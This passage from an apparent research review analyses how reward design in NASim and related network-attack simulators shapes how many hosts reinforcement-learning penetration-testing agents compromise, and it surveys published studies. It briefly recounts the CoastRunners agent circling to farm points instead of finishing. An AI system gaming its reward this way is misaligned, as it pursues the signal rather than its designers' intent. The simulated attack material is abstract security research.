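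NASim's per-host reward is not potential-based shaping, because NASim never subtracts the reward when the episode ends. Let the potential Φ be 10 times the number of ordinary hosts on which the agent has root. Without discounting, taking such a host raises Φ by 10 and so earns 10. But Φ has to return to 0 at the end of the episode, so potential-based shaping would subtract 10 for each of those hosts on the agent's final action.

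The repayment would reverse the earlier result for five hosts under the mixed reward, where the full attack earned 219 and the shortest attack 194. If the agent had to return the 30 it received for the three ordinary hosts, the full attack would earn only 189, and the shortest attack would be best again. The agent would still get an early signal for each foothold while learning. With discounting, the formula also subtracts a small amount at every step, equal to 1 − γ times the current potential.

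*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, without further assumptions about the task, any addition outside this form (apart from rescaling the original reward) may make a worse policy look best. A per-host payment outside this form can still leave the best attack unchanged. The generator's default payment of 1, for example, is too small to justify an exploit and an escalation. The break-even calculation identifies which payments change the best attack on a given network.

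### Collecting once and collecting forever

A familiar example of a badly chosen reward comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game on which OpenAI trained an agent in 2016. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the targets reappeared after a while. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and didn't finish the race.

NASim pays only once for each host, so an agent can't collect the same payment repeatedly. In the "tiny" scenario with γ = 0.99, a payment of 2.1 for root on (1, 0) is just above the break-even value of 1.99, so the best policy spends one extra step there and then takes the last target. If NASim paid 2.1 every time the agent repeated the escalation, each repeat would earn 1.1 after costs. Repeating it forever would be worth 1.1/(1 − 0.99) = 110, which is more than the 99 for finishing. The break-even payment would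 still be 1.99, but an agent paid more than that would keep repeating the escalation until it reached the step limit.

If each host is rewarded only once, the total reward from ordinary hosts is limited, but the limit rises with the size of the network. The largest scenario supplied with NASim has 95 hosts, two of them sensitive. With a reward of 100 for each sensitive host and 10 for each ordinary one, the sensitive hosts would be worth 200 in total and the ordinary hosts 930. If each ordinary host needed an exploit and a privilege escalation, taking all 93 would require at least 186 actions, and the scenario allows 30,000.

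## Which rewards have NASim studies used, and what did they measure?

Most published NASim experiments have rewarded agents only for taking sensitive hosts. One rewarded them for every host, but its goal was also to take every host. As of December 2026, no published NASim experiment appears to keep the goal fixed, vary the reward for ordinary hosts and count the hosts the agent takes. Attack lengths in the existing studies still offer some indirect evidence, because the length of an attack limits how many hosts the agent can take.

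### Early experiments with a sensitive-host reward

Schwartz tested agents on three networks of 16 machines, with the sensitive-host reward described earlier. One network followed a layout from earlier research, one represented a single office, and one a company with several sites. An episode ended when the agent had taken both sensitive machines or after 500 steps.

Two of the three learning algorithms were tabular, meaning they stored a separate estimate for every combination of state and action. They differed in how they chose which actions to explore. The third, deep Q-learning, used a neural network to produce the estimates. Schwartz trained each agent for two minutes, then ran it 30 times on the same simulated network, making it choose a random action 5% of the time.

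The deep Q-learning agent won every run. The tabular agents won between 90% and 100% of their runs, depending on the network. An agent that acted randomly won 40% of its runs on the standard network and 53% on the multi-site network. It won 97% on the single-office network, where one of the trained agents won 90%.

The returns show more about which machines the agents took. In a won episode, the agent collected a total of 20 for the two sensitive machines and lost 1 per action, so its return was 20 minus the number of actions. Winning required taking at least three machines, and one action can take at most one. The deep Q-learning agent's best return on the single-office network was 17, so it used three actions, which must all have been successful exploits of needed machines. Its best return on the other two networks was 16, so it had one extra action, which it could have used for a scan,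 a failed exploit or an unneeded machine. The random agent's best return on the single-office network was −49, which means it used 69 actions, more than enough to take all 16 machines.

Those figures come from the best of 30 runs, in which the agent was probably lucky with its exploits. But Schwartz also found that the average return during training approached the theoretical maximum on all three networks. The maximum was 17, the value of the two targets minus the penalty for three exploits that all work the first time. The trained agents therefore can't have used many actions on extra machines.

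Schwartz then varied the size of the network from 3 to 43 machines. All three algorithms did well up to 18 machines, and the better tabular one did well up to 33. In discussing how deep Q-learning might cope with larger networks, Schwartz noted that many machines are off the best path and can be ignored. The tests measured the share of runs won and the average return, which don't show whether the agents ignored those machines.

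### A decoy with a negative value

Later studies also gave rewards only for targets. *Behaviour-Diverse Automatic Penetration Testing* (Yang and Liu, 2022) gives the agent essentially the same objective in NASim as Schwartz did.

In *GAIL-PT*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2022) collected the moves made in successful, low-cost attacks and trained a neural network to tell them apart from the agent's own. They used the neural network's output as an extra reward for moves that resembled the collected ones. The agent used Q-learning in a network of eight hosts, two of them sensitive. It received a reward of 100 from NASim for each sensitive host, and its task was to take both in as few operations as possible. Chen and colleagues reported that the extra reward helped the agent find better attack paths than plain Q-learning, both in this network and in a larger one.

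They ran the eight-host network in two versions, one with (3, 2) as a normal host and one with it as a honeypot with a value of −100. This is the closest these studies come to varying the payment for a host outside the goal, but it lowers the payment from 0, which is already below the break-even payment. If the agent can reach both targets without root access on (3, 2), the best policy in both versions is not to seek root there. The comparison can therefore show whether a penalty keeps an agent away from a host, but not whether a payment attracts one.

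The imitation reward would also make any count of hosts harder to interpret. It favors actions from a known low-cost attack, so an agent might skip unneeded hosts because the collected attacks skipped them, regardless of NASim's own rewards.

### When taking every host is the goal

In *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Becker, Reti and colleagues (2024) instead had their agent try to compromise as many machines as possible, with root access on each. The agent earned 100 for every compromised host and 50 for the entry host where it started. Exploits carried a penalty of 3, and scans, wiretapping and the first break-in a penalty of 1. They explained their choice of reward by citing CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent collected points instead of finishing the race.

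One study extended NASim so that an agent could intercept passwords and reuse stolen ones, and built three small scenarios. In scenario A, three of four machines have software flaws that give root access. Scenario B has two machines, and the agent can take one of them by intercepting an unencrypted password. In scenario C, the agent breaks into one machine, cracks a weakly protected password stored there and uses it to log into the second. An episode ended when the agent had taken every machine it could take, or after 100 steps.

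Every host the agent can take counts towards this goal, so no host is off-path. The researchers wanted the agent to take all of them, so the reward suited their goal. The same reward would work badly with a narrower goal. If a tester wanted only one of the three vulnerable machines in scenario A, the other two would be off-path, since all three are in the attacker's own subnet. The agent would still earn 100 for each, far more than the few actions needed to take them would subtract, so the best policy would take both before finishing with the target.

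Becker and colleagues list maximum rewards, before action costs, of 350 for scenario A, 250 for B and 150 for C, but the values for B and C are swapped. In B the agent can take one machine besides the entry host, for a total of 150, and in C it can take two, for a total of 250. Their results confirm this. The maxima after costs are 334 for A, 140 for B and 236 for C, and 236 would be impossible if the agent could collect only 150 in C.

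To keep the agents from memorizing addresses, the researchers trained them on 24 arrangements of the hosts in each scenario. The A3C algorithm, which trains several copies of the agent in parallel, solved all 24 in every scenario. Q-learning solved all 24 in scenario A, 14 in B and 16 in C, and deep Q-learning failed as soon as it had to learn two arrangements at once. A single A3C agent solved all 72 arrangements across the three scenarios after 200 million training steps instead of 8 million.

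Becker and colleagues also counted actions, because more actions take more time and make an attack easier to detect. They compared the agents with Penbox, an automated tool that follows a fixed decision tree. The A3C agents trained on a single scenario needed an average of 6.5 actions in B, compared with 21.5 for Penbox. In C they needed 13.5, compared with 23.5, and in A the two were almost equal, at 17.4 and 17.5. The agent trained on all three scenarios needed 22.3 actions in A, more than Penbox.

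### Larger networks: NASimJax

Simon and colleagues trained agents on randomly generated networks of 16, 26 and 40 hosts. Agents received a reward of 50 for each sensitive host, and the discovery reward and action costs were those described earlier. An episode ended when the agent had the required access on every sensitive host, or after 300 to 500 steps, depending on network size.

The written reward rule adds a "host value bonus" after any successful privilege escalation, so it is unclear whether only sensitive hosts earn it. If the rule is taken literally, each host would earn a reward of 50, far above the break-even reward of about 6.5 calculated earlier for these action costs. The best policy would then compromise almost every host it could.

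In describing their experiments, however, Simon and colleagues call the same 50 the "sensitive host reward" and explain that it far outweighs the cost of the actions. They mention no reward for taking other hosts, so the agent probably gets none for them.

Simon and colleagues mainly measured the solve rate, the share of networks in which the agent took every sensitive host. On 40-host networks, after a billion training steps, the better of two standard algorithms reached about 37% and the other about 15%. Agents trained on sparsely connected networks did best on the 26- and 40-host networks, even when the test networks were denser than any they had seen in training.

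Agents trained on dense networks did poorly when each episode used a new network drawn at random. At 26 hosts, agents with memory trained this way solved about 19% of the test networks. The solve rate stayed above 90% when training focused on networks where agents still had much to learn.

None of these figures measures how many hosts the agents took. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the solve rate doesn't measure the efficiency of the agent's actions, its stealth or the quality of the attack path. They don't report the length of the attacks, so it isn't possible to put a limit on the number of hosts taken, as it is with Schwartz's returns. An agent in NASimJax learns whether a host is sensitive only by breaking into it, so an agent with a high solve rate may still have searched much of the network.

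### Counting captured hosts: DYNAS

*DYNAS* (Hassan, Islam and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the footprint because it reports the average number of hosts captured per episode, but it counts only sensitive hosts. Its simulator extends NASimEmu, itself an extension of NASim, and adds an intrusion-detection system that can isolate or patch hosts in response to the attack. The agent receives a reward when it first gains root on a sensitive host and a penalty when the detection system responds. It receives no reward for capturing ordinary hosts.

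In DYNAS, an episode ends only when the agent chooses to stop or reaches 400 steps. The agent could therefore continue after taking the last sensitive host, although it would have no rewards left to collect.

With the defenses switched off, Hassan and colleagues compared four agents on a network of 83 hosts (39 sensitive) and a variant with 86 hosts (41 sensitive). Their own two-level agent has a manager that chooses a subgoal and a worker that chooses the actions to reach it. It captured an average of 36.13 sensitive hosts in 103 steps on the first network and 36.68 in 106 steps on the second. A simpler agent based on a graph neural network captured slightly more, averaging 36.91 and 37.10.

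Episode length limits how many ordinary hosts the two-level agent could have taken. In the 86-host network no exploit gives root directly, so each sensitive host requires at least an exploit and an escalation. Capturing an average of 36.68 sensitive hosts therefore takes at least 73 of the 106 actions. That leaves at most 33 actions for scans, failed attempts and ordinary hosts, so the agent entered at most 33 of the 45 ordinary hosts on average.

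The true number is probably much lower. When Hassan and colleagues estimated the effort needed for each network, they assumed that exploits and escalations succeed about 80% of the time. At that rate, the captures alone would take about 92 actions, leaving about 15 for everything else, including the scans the agent needed to discover the subnets. Averages of zero and ten ordinary hosts are both possible.

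For longer episodes, the limit is too loose to be useful. In another test, Hassan and colleagues trained the two-level agent with all defenses active from the start. On the 83-host network, it captured 29.59 sensitive hosts and used all 400 steps. When they introduced the defenses in stages during training, it captured 30.37 in 113 steps. The captures are almost the same, but the first agent took nearly 290 more actions. It could have used them to break into every ordinary host or none without changing the number of sensitive hosts captured.

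### The missing comparison

The table lists what each study paid for and what its results say about off-path hosts.

| Study | Payment, before action costs | End of an episode | Networks | Main measures | Evidence on off-path hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz | 10 per sensitive host | Both sensitive hosts taken, or 500 steps | 16 hosts, and 3 to 43 in tests of size | Solve rate, return | Best deep Q-learning runs had room for at most one |
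| Chen and colleagues | 100 per sensitive host, −100 for a decoy, plus a reward for imitation | Sensitive hosts taken | 8 hosts, and a larger network | Attack paths compared with plain Q-learning | Tests a penalty, not a payment |
| Becker and colleagues | 100 per host, 50 for the entry host | Every vulnerable host taken, or 100 steps | 5 hosts, including the entry host | Solve rate, return, number of actions | None, because no host is off-path |
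| Simon and colleagues (NASimJax) | 50 per sensitive host, 1 per host discovered | All sensitive hosts taken, or 300–500 steps | 16, 26 and 40 hosts | Solve rate | None |
| Hassan and colleagues | Sensitive hosts only, with a penalty for detection | Agent stops, or 400 steps | 83 and 86 hosts in the tests without defenses | Return, episode length, sensitive hosts captured | At most 33 on average in one test |

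Simon, Libin and Mees (2025), in *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, also used an extended version of NASim, which generated a new network for every episode. They compared learning algorithms, not reward designs.

Comparing results across these studies can't replace the missing experiment. Becker and colleagues' agents took every host they could, while Schwartz's best agents took three or four of 16. But the studies also differ in their goals, networks, action costs and algorithms, any of which could change how many hosts the agents take. The goal alone accounts for most of the difference between these results.

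### Why solve rates and returns miss extra hosts

The solve rate measures only whether the agent reached the goal, so an attack that compromised three hosts counts the same as one that compromised sixteen. Schwartz's random agent reached the goal in 97% of its runs on the single-office network, nearly as often as the best trained agent, although even the random agent's shortest attack there took 69 actions.

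The return is more sensitive, but it combines several things in one number. With a sensitive-host reward and no penalties, every won episode gives the same total reward, so the return varies only with the cost of the actions. It therefore doesn't show whether an agent wasted actions on an unneeded host or on something else. In the five-host network used earlier, every action costs 1 and the shortest attack has a return of 194. If one agent breaks into an unneeded host with a single exploit and another has one exploit fail, both win with a return of 193, but the first has compromised four hosts and the second three.

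In scenario A of Becker and colleagues' study, Penbox and the A3C agent both took every vulnerable machine in all 24 arrangements, but Penbox averaged a return of 317.5 and the agent 301.9. A small difference in the number of actions explains part of the gap. The rest comes from the type of action, since each exploit subtracts 3 from the return and each scan subtracts 1. From the totals, about 15 of the agent's 17 actions must have subtracted 3, compared with seven or eight of Penbox's, so the agent was mostly trying exploits without scanning first.

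The cause of such a gap is harder to identify in DYNAS because the published averages fit several explanations. On the 86-host network, the graph-network agent captured slightly more sensitive hosts than the two-level agent, in only six more steps, but its return was 30.0 compared with 48.4. It may have used exploits that deducted more from its reward, failed more often, captured less valuable hosts or broken into a larger number of ordinary hosts.

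Failed runs can also hide the effect of extra hosts on the average return. In Schwartz's tests, an agent that reached the step limit without taking a sensitive host earned −500, so one such run in 30 lowered the average by about 17 points. An agent would have to add 17 unnecessary actions to every run to lose as much, so a difference of one or two hosts per run would be too small to notice in the average.

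Rewarding agents for ordinary hosts makes the return harder to interpret. Under the mixed reward of 100 for a sensitive host and 10 for an ordinary one, compromising an unneeded machine with one exploit and one escalation adds 8 to the return. An agent that does this and wastes eight actions elsewhere gets the same return as one that does neither. Using the sensitive-host reward to score agents trained with different rewards would put them on the same scale, but it would still not distinguish actions spent on extra hosts from failed exploits and needless scans.

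If a study reports both the return and the total action cost, readers can count some of the hosts the agent compromised. Adding the two gives the total reward before costs, and if ordinary hosts carry equal rewards, this total shows how many of them the agent has root access on. The same calculation showed earlier that NASim's random agent sometimes won without collecting every reward. But the total leaves out hosts where the agent gained only user access. When only sensitive hosts are rewarded, it is also the same in every won episode, so it doesn't show how many other hosts the agent compromised.

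For a full count, a researcher only has to add up the "compromised" entries in NASim's host records when the episode ends.

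## Do agents paid only for sensitive hosts also take hosts they do not need?

Agents rewarded only for sensitive hosts can also take hosts they do not need, for reasons unrelated to the reward. To skip every unneeded host, an agent must have a complete map of the network, which it rarely does. It may therefore break into ordinary hosts while looking for the targets or for a way into further subnets. It may also have learned badly, still act partly at random, or have no rule for when to stop. So when an agent takes many hosts, a per-host reward is not necessarily the cause.

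### Looking for hidden targets

Suppose a subnet contains n hosts that look alike from outside, and m of them are sensitive. An agent that has to find every target will enter, on average,

m(n + 1)/(m + 1)

hosts before it has them all. In NASim's five-host network, one of the three user machines is a target. An agent new to that network would enter two of them on average if it couldn't tell them apart. With one target among five hosts, it would enter three. No order of attack does better, so these extra break-ins aren't errors, even though the hosts are off-path.

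Until version 0.9.0, this search was more intrusive because an agent in NASim's default mode had to gain root access to learn that a host was worthless. It saw a host's value only on the step when it received that value. The new rule lets an agent leave a worthless host without seeking root access. NASim's *A simple and fast simulator for remote network pen-testing* dates the change to December 20, 2021.

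If exploits give user access and every action succeeds, an agent in the subnet with one target among five hosts enters three hosts on average under either rule. Under the old rule, it needed an exploit and an escalation for each host it checked, so it took six actions on average and gained root access on three hosts. Under the new rule, it needs three exploits and one escalation, and gains root access only on the target.

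A footprint count should therefore include every host the agent entered, at any level of access, because the intrusion begins at entry. A separate figure should give the number of hosts the agent fully controls. If a researcher counted only hosts with root access, the footprint in this example would fall from three to one between two versions of the simulator, although the agent broke into the same number of machines.

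### NASimEmu: unknown targets and no signal to stop

Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2023), in *NASimEmu*, extended NASim so that agents face more of a real attacker's uncertainty. Their simulator shuffles host and subnet numbers at the start of each episode to keep agents from memorizing addresses. It rewards only root access on sensitive hosts and subtracts a small amount for every step. Taking all the targets doesn't end the episode, since a real attacker wouldn't know how many there are. The agent has to choose a special action to stop.

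An agent that can stop has to decide whether another host is worth checking. Suppose a sensitive host gives a reward of 100, and an exploit and an escalation cost 1 each and always work. If the exploit shows whether the host is sensitive, the agent can escalate only when it is. Entering a host that has probability q of being sensitive then has a positive expected return when 99q > 1, which means q must be just over 1%. Under NASim's old rule, finding out took root access, so q had to exceed 2%. In a subnet where each host has a 5% chance of being sensitive, the best policy would enter every host it could, although on average 19 out of 20 would be ordinary and earn no reward.

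Janisch and colleagues gave every attack in their experiments 20 steps and left the question of when to stop to later research. One of their training scenarios has no sensitive hosts, so any host the agents took there was unneeded. The best policy would stop as soon as it recognized this scenario, but their agents couldn't stop early.

The need for a foothold leads to the same result in two other scenarios. In the first, a sensitive subnet and a user subnet both lie behind the entry host, and the user subnet is a dead end. In the second, a subnet of highly sensitive databases lies behind the user subnet. The agent needs to break into a user machine only in the second network, but it may have to break into one and scan from it to learn which network it is in.

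Janisch and colleagues compared two neural networks, one that reads the hosts as a fixed list and one that applies the same calculation to each host. Both did about equally well on the kinds of network they had trained on, but the second did better on new layouts. The researchers measured average reward per step, which rises when an agent takes sensitive hosts quickly. This measure doesn't count the ordinary hosts the agent enters.

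Their log of a single attack is more informative on that point. The agent, trained in the simulator, attacked real software on a small network of virtual machines. It broke into the entry host, scanned from there and discovered four hosts in two more subnets. It scanned one of these, (4, 0), and got in after some failed attempts. It found no sensitive data there and moved on without seeking root. Then it scanned (3, 0) in the other subnet, broke in, found sensitive data and escalated to root.

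The agent entered three hosts and gained root access on one. It had discovered (3, 0) before it touched (4, 0), so it didn't need (4, 0) to reach (3, 0). In this case, an agent rewarded only for sensitive hosts took a host it didn't need, and a count of hosts with root access would not have included it.

The cause is less clear. Janisch and colleagues suggest that the agent learned from the failed search that it was probably in the user subnet, so the break-in gave it some useful information. But one scan of (3, 0) would have pointed to the right subnet more easily, because every sensitive host in these scenarios runs the database service MySQL, and the agent's scan had already shown that (4, 0) didn't. The agent also spent several steps on process scans, which do nothing in this setup. Poor training may explain the surplus host just as well as hidden targets do. In a separate simulated attack,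 a trained agent scanned the hosts of a sensitive subnet one by one and broke into those that ran MySQL.

### Attackers that ignore the reward

If search alone can lead an attacker to take hosts it doesn't need, attackers that don't learn from rewards should take them too. Reti, Elzer and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Deception and Moving Target Defense with Network Attack Simulation*, ran three such attackers, which follow fixed rules, in an extended NASim. The one they call "standard" scans the subnet, picks a host at random, scans and attacks it until it succeeds or runs out of options, and then picks another. If three of ten hosts are sensitive and the attacker can break into all ten, it should enter more than eight hosts before it has all three, according to the formula above.

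Reti and colleagues' honeypots offer an indirect measure of how many hosts the attackers took, which the paper didn't report. An attacker lost as soon as it exploited a honeypot, even if it gained only user access. With two honeypots and three sensitive hosts in the network, the standard attacker won 55% of the time when it needed only one sensitive host and 5% when it needed all three.

An attacker that chose hosts at random would get results close to these. It would have a 60% chance of reaching a sensitive host before either honeypot, and a 10% chance of reaching all three sensitive hosts before either honeypot. The match isn't exact, and honeypots don't explain every defeat, since the attacker won only 77% of its runs on ten-host networks that had none. Still, most of the damage is what we should expect from an attacker that can't tell which hosts it needs.

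### Inspecting learned policies in StochNASim

In their 2025 study, Simon and colleagues examined the behavior of learning agents move by move. Their version of NASim, StochNASim, generates a new network of five to eight hosts for each episode, two of them sensitive. It uses the same reward equation as the later NASimJax, which gives the agent a host's value when an escalation succeeds.

A sensitive host is worth 100 points and an ordinary host 5, so strictly speaking the reward is mixed. But 5 points is too little to justify a detour. Each exploit or escalation attempt subtracts 3 points and succeeds 90% of the time, so gaining root on an off-path host, which takes one of each, subtracts about 6.7 points on average.

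However, the payment can matter once the agent is already inside an ordinary host. Escalation alone lowers the agent's reward by about 3.3. If the only other task left is to escalate on the last target, and γ is 0.99, the break-even payment is about 4.4. With a larger payment, an agent that enters an ordinary host during its search would gain by taking root before it moves on. The agent needs root access on some ordinary hosts anyway, because StochNASim allows subnet scans only from hosts the agent fully controls.

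Simon and colleagues compared five versions of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Plain PPO received only the latest observation. Another version received the last several observations, and a third received a running record of everything the agent had discovered. The other two used neural networks with a learned memory, an LSTM and a Transformer-XL. Simon and colleagues tuned each version over 250 trials and then trained it five times from different random starting points.

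The version with the running record worked best, learning in about one million steps, compared with two million for the Transformer-XL and four million for the others. By the end, three versions (the running record, the recent observations and the Transformer-XL) finished an attack in 15 to 20 steps on average, yet their returns ranged from about 140 to 180. To find out why, Simon and colleagues ran the best agent of each type for 50 episodes on the same sequence of networks and categorized its actions. They then examined one representative attack by each agent on a five-host network.

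The agents learned very different policies. The Transformer-XL agent learned not to scan hosts. It tried every exploit in turn until one worked, and then every escalation. The agent with recent observations matched its escalations to what it had found but still tried exploits one after another. The agent with the running record scanned first and then usually chose an action that fitted, which Simon and colleagues considered optimal. The LSTM agent used scans but needed almost twice as many steps, and plain PPO used all action types fairly evenly.

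Simon and colleagues don't report that any agent paid only for sensitive hosts took hosts it didn't need, but they also didn't count such hosts. Their comparison covers kinds of action and doesn't separate exploits on necessary hosts from exploits on unnecessary ones. They recorded every action and whether it succeeded, and each action has a specific target, so they could have used the same 50 episodes to count the hosts each agent took.

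Wasted attempts could explain the full length of the brute-force attacks. Each host runs one of two operating systems, one of two services and one of two processes, so one in four exploits and one in four privilege escalations work on it. Trying the exploits or the escalations in order takes about 2.9 attempts on average, including the occasional failure of the right one. Taking root on just three hosts, the entry host and the two targets, would therefore need about 18 actions, which is within the measured range. But the agent with the running record also finished in 15 to 20 steps and wasted far fewer attempts. It probably used the remaining steps for scans, but the networks are so small that the step count alone can't rule out break-ins at all the other hosts.

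We can't tell from the return either whether the agents take surplus hosts. Taking root on one lowers the return by only about 1.7 points on average, because the reward of 5 offsets most of the points deducted for the actions. Taking two in every attack would lower it by about 3 points, which is small compared with the 40-point spread among the three fastest versions.

In another of their experiments, an agent trained on four fixed networks averaged a return of 195 on them but failed badly on new ones. An agent trained on a new network every time averaged 167 on both familiar and unfamiliar networks. Much of the 28-point difference is probably due to the second agent having to find out what is where, through scans, failed exploits and perhaps some break-ins at the wrong hosts.

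Agents can take fewer unneeded hosts when network layouts are regular. All versions of the agent except the LSTM did best on seven-host networks. Simon and colleagues think this is because the generator always puts the seventh host last in the user subnet, so agents can learn to look for a target there.

Random actions also lead agents to take surplus hosts, though few in short attacks. Plain PPO performed best with the tested setting that encouraged the most randomness, since an agent without memory has little else to rely on. In a seven-host network with four off-path hosts, only about 4 of the 96 actions would break into one of those four, so an agent that took one random action per attack would add a surplus host in fewer than one attack in twenty. An agent that acted randomly for hundreds of steps would break into most of the four.

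### Many wasted actions, no surplus hosts

Two researchers at Sandia, a US national laboratory, compared learned attacks with cruder ones on a simulated solar power plant. Fragkos and Jones, in *Hacking Distributed Energy Resource Power Plant Infrastructure using Reinforcement Learning*, trained one agent with deep Q-learning and one with deep SARSA, a related method that learns from the action the agent actually takes next. A brute-force attacker worked through all possible actions, and a random attacker picked among them. The numbers of actions each needed were:

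| Objective | Learning agents | Brute force | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan a subnet | 2 | 52 | 12 |
| Scan services and processes on three machines | 22 to 28 | Over 200 | Over 200 |
| Gain root on the same three machines | Within 25 on average | About 188 | Over 400 |

These are large differences in efficiency, but in the last task successful attacks can't have differed in which hosts they took. The network has five hosts, three of which are targets. The firewall lets an attacker reach the targets only through a controller, and the controller only through the entry server. A successful attack therefore takes all five hosts, whether it needs 25 actions or 400.

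The agents also earned rewards beyond those for sensitive hosts, including 50 for a successful service or process scan and 100 for a privilege escalation. In the root-access task, the learning agents' total rewards rose above 600, more than twice the 300 that three escalations could earn.

Most of the exploits that the agents used in the scanning task were probably needed, although Fragkos and Jones describe them as unnecessary. An agent needs a foothold on a host to scan its processes, so the task requires successful exploits on all five hosts. At the study's success rates, that takes six attempts on average. The deep SARSA agent used six exploits when it could see the whole network and ten when it couldn't, and the deep Q-learning agent used nine and eleven.

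### Separating payment from the other causes

Comparing an agent's footprint with the smallest possible one mixes all these causes together. Suppose an agent attacks unfamiliar networks with the five-host layout and can't tell the three user machines apart. With a sensitive-host reward, it enters an average of four hosts: the entry server, the sensitive server and two user machines. With a per-host reward well above break-even, it enters all five. The minimum is three, so a researcher who saw only the second agent might attribute both surplus hosts to the per-host reward, even though the agent would have entered one of them on average while searching without that reward.

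Isolating the effect of the reward requires comparing the footprints of agents trained with different rewards on the same networks. Everything else has to match, including the learning algorithm, the amount of training, the discount factor, the rule for ending an episode and what the agent can see. Each reward also needs several training runs, because two agents trained in the same way can learn different policies.

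Rewarding an agent for every host gives it a reason to take more of them, but frequent small rewards may also help it learn faster and make fewer mistakes, so it could take fewer hosts early in training. To measure the incentive alone, researchers should compare the two agents after both have stopped improving, with random exploration switched off.

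## What do other network simulators show about paying for intermediate steps?

The usual reason for rewarding an agent before it reaches its goal is to speed up learning. An agent rewarded only at the end of a long attack may go through many episodes without any reward, and until it earns one, it can't tell which actions are useful. Several simulators besides NASim therefore reward attackers for intermediate steps, and researchers have measured how such rewards affect agents that defend networks.

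### Why a reward at the end is hard to learn from

In NetSecGame, agents break into an office network and steal data. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Lukáš, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 11 hosts. The agent starts on a random client machine. It has to get into the server subnet, find the server with the data, take it over and send the data to a machine on the internet. The agent earns 100 for success and loses 1 for each step, 5 for a false positive and 10 for a failed action.

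They estimate that the agent has between 10 and 100 valid actions at a typical moment. Suppose the attack needs eight successful actions in order, and only one of 50 valid actions moves it forward at each stage. A wrong action doesn't undo earlier progress, so an agent that picks at random would need about 400 actions to win. If the episode ends sooner, the agent receives only penalties. If it does win, the learning algorithm has to work out which eight of the 400 actions mattered. If every stage were rewarded, the agent would earn its first reward after about 50 actions, and the algorithm would have far fewer actions to sort through.

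Lukáš and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they stored copies of successful and useful steps in a separate memory so that the agent would train on them more often. This doesn't change the reward, so the best policy stays the same. Second, for one agent only, they added 50 to the reward for any action that changed the state, subtracted 50 for any action that didn't, and then divided the total by ten.

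The state lists everything the agent has discovered or controls, so breaking into any new host counts as a change. To take over a known machine in its own subnet, the agent has to find the machine's services and exploit one. If both actions succeed, each earns (50 − 1)/10 = 4.9, for a total of 9.8. The agent can still take the action that wins the episode afterward, which earns about 15. The best policy under this reward would therefore break into unneeded hosts before stealing the data. Lukáš and colleagues compared agents by win rate, return, number of steps and mix of actions, so we don't know whether this agent broke into unneeded hosts.

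### What attack simulators pay for

Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021) introduced CyberBattleSim, in which an attacker starts with one infected machine and tries to spread. The attacker's reward depends on the value of each machine it takes, and a database server is worth more than a test machine. *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) gives 100 as an example value for a domain controller, the server that manages a network's accounts. According to *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023), the reward also depends on the type of action and its result, and the attacker loses reward for attempting an impossible action.

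This is much like a NASim scenario in which every host has its own value. But Microsoft's benchmark measured how many actions an agent needed to take over the whole network, so no host was off the path to the goal. In one small example, the best attack took about 20 actions, and people needed about 50 on their first attempt.

Terranova, Lahmadi and Chrisment (2024), in *Leveraging Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Attack Paths Prediction*, had a good reason to reward wide attacks. They wanted to help defenders find weak points without guessing what an intruder would be after. Their reward, based on CyberBattleSim's, adds up several terms:

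reward = value of nodes taken + nodes discovered + credentials found + bonus for a first success − action cost − penalties

Each term except the penalties has an adjustable weight. Terranova and colleagues gave the machines random values between 0 and 100 and chose weights that favored general control of the network over any particular target. Their agents found about 80% of the attack paths within 1,500 steps on networks they had not trained on. A narrow attack would have been a failure because it would have left weaknesses unreported.

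A later extension, C-CyberBattleSim, makes the reward depend on the attacker's goal. Its *Threat Models and Reward Function* section lists three goals: control as many nodes as possible, disable as much of the network as possible, or discover every node and steal all its data. The reward is a weighted sum of bonuses minus a weighted sum of penalties, with terms that include the value of nodes owned, the number of nodes discovered, privilege escalation and winning the episode. As its *POMDP Formulation* section explains, an agent can own a node with only basic privileges, so this simulator, unlike NASim, can reward entry and escalation separately.

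Comparing agents trained for C-CyberBattleSim's three goals wouldn't isolate the effect of rewarding agents for hosts, because the condition that ends an episode also changes with the goal. Under the control goal, for example, the episode ends when the agent has root access on every node it can reach and control. A cleaner test would keep one of the other goals and change only the weight on node ownership.

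Rewards for the goal alone can be frequent if the goal has many parts. In *The MAL Simulator*, Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to read and modify the data on every host in networks drawn from a 37-machine network. Each of these goal steps earned a reward based on the host's importance, and every other step earned −1. After only 10,240 training steps, the agent averaged a return of −301 on 15 unfamiliar networks, compared with −717 to −797 for random, breadth-first and depth-first search.

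Every finished attack receives the same goal rewards, so the gap of more than 400 points should come almost entirely from wasted steps. It can't come from attacking unneeded hosts, because the data on every host was part of the goal.

### Payment on every turn

CybORG, the simulator behind the CAGE series of network-defense competitions, rewards the attacker for holding a host rather than for taking it. Its network has five user machines, three enterprise servers, three operational machines and an operational server that a factory depends on. Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* that, on every turn, the attacker earns 0.1 for each ordinary host on which it has administrator access and 1 for each server. Disrupting the operational server earns 10. The defender loses the same amounts, plus 1 whenever it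 restores a machine to a clean state.

In NASim, a host earns the same payment whenever the agent takes it, apart from discounting. In CybORG, its worth depends on how much time is left. An attacker that earns r per turn from a host and holds it for n turns collects

r(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) = r(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, holding an ordinary host for 100 turns is worth about 6.3, but holding it for ten is worth less than 1. An attacker that learned from this reward would have a reason to take such hosts early, whereas NASim's one-time reward favors taking them late.

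Rewarding the attacker on every turn also changes when a detour is worthwhile. Suppose the attacker can already disrupt the operational server on every turn, all its actions succeed and rewards aren't discounted. Taking another known machine requires a port scan, an exploit and an escalation, so the attacker gives up three disruptions worth a total of 30. It can't recover that much from an ordinary host in a 100-turn episode, but it can from an enterprise server if it then holds the server for more than 30 turns.

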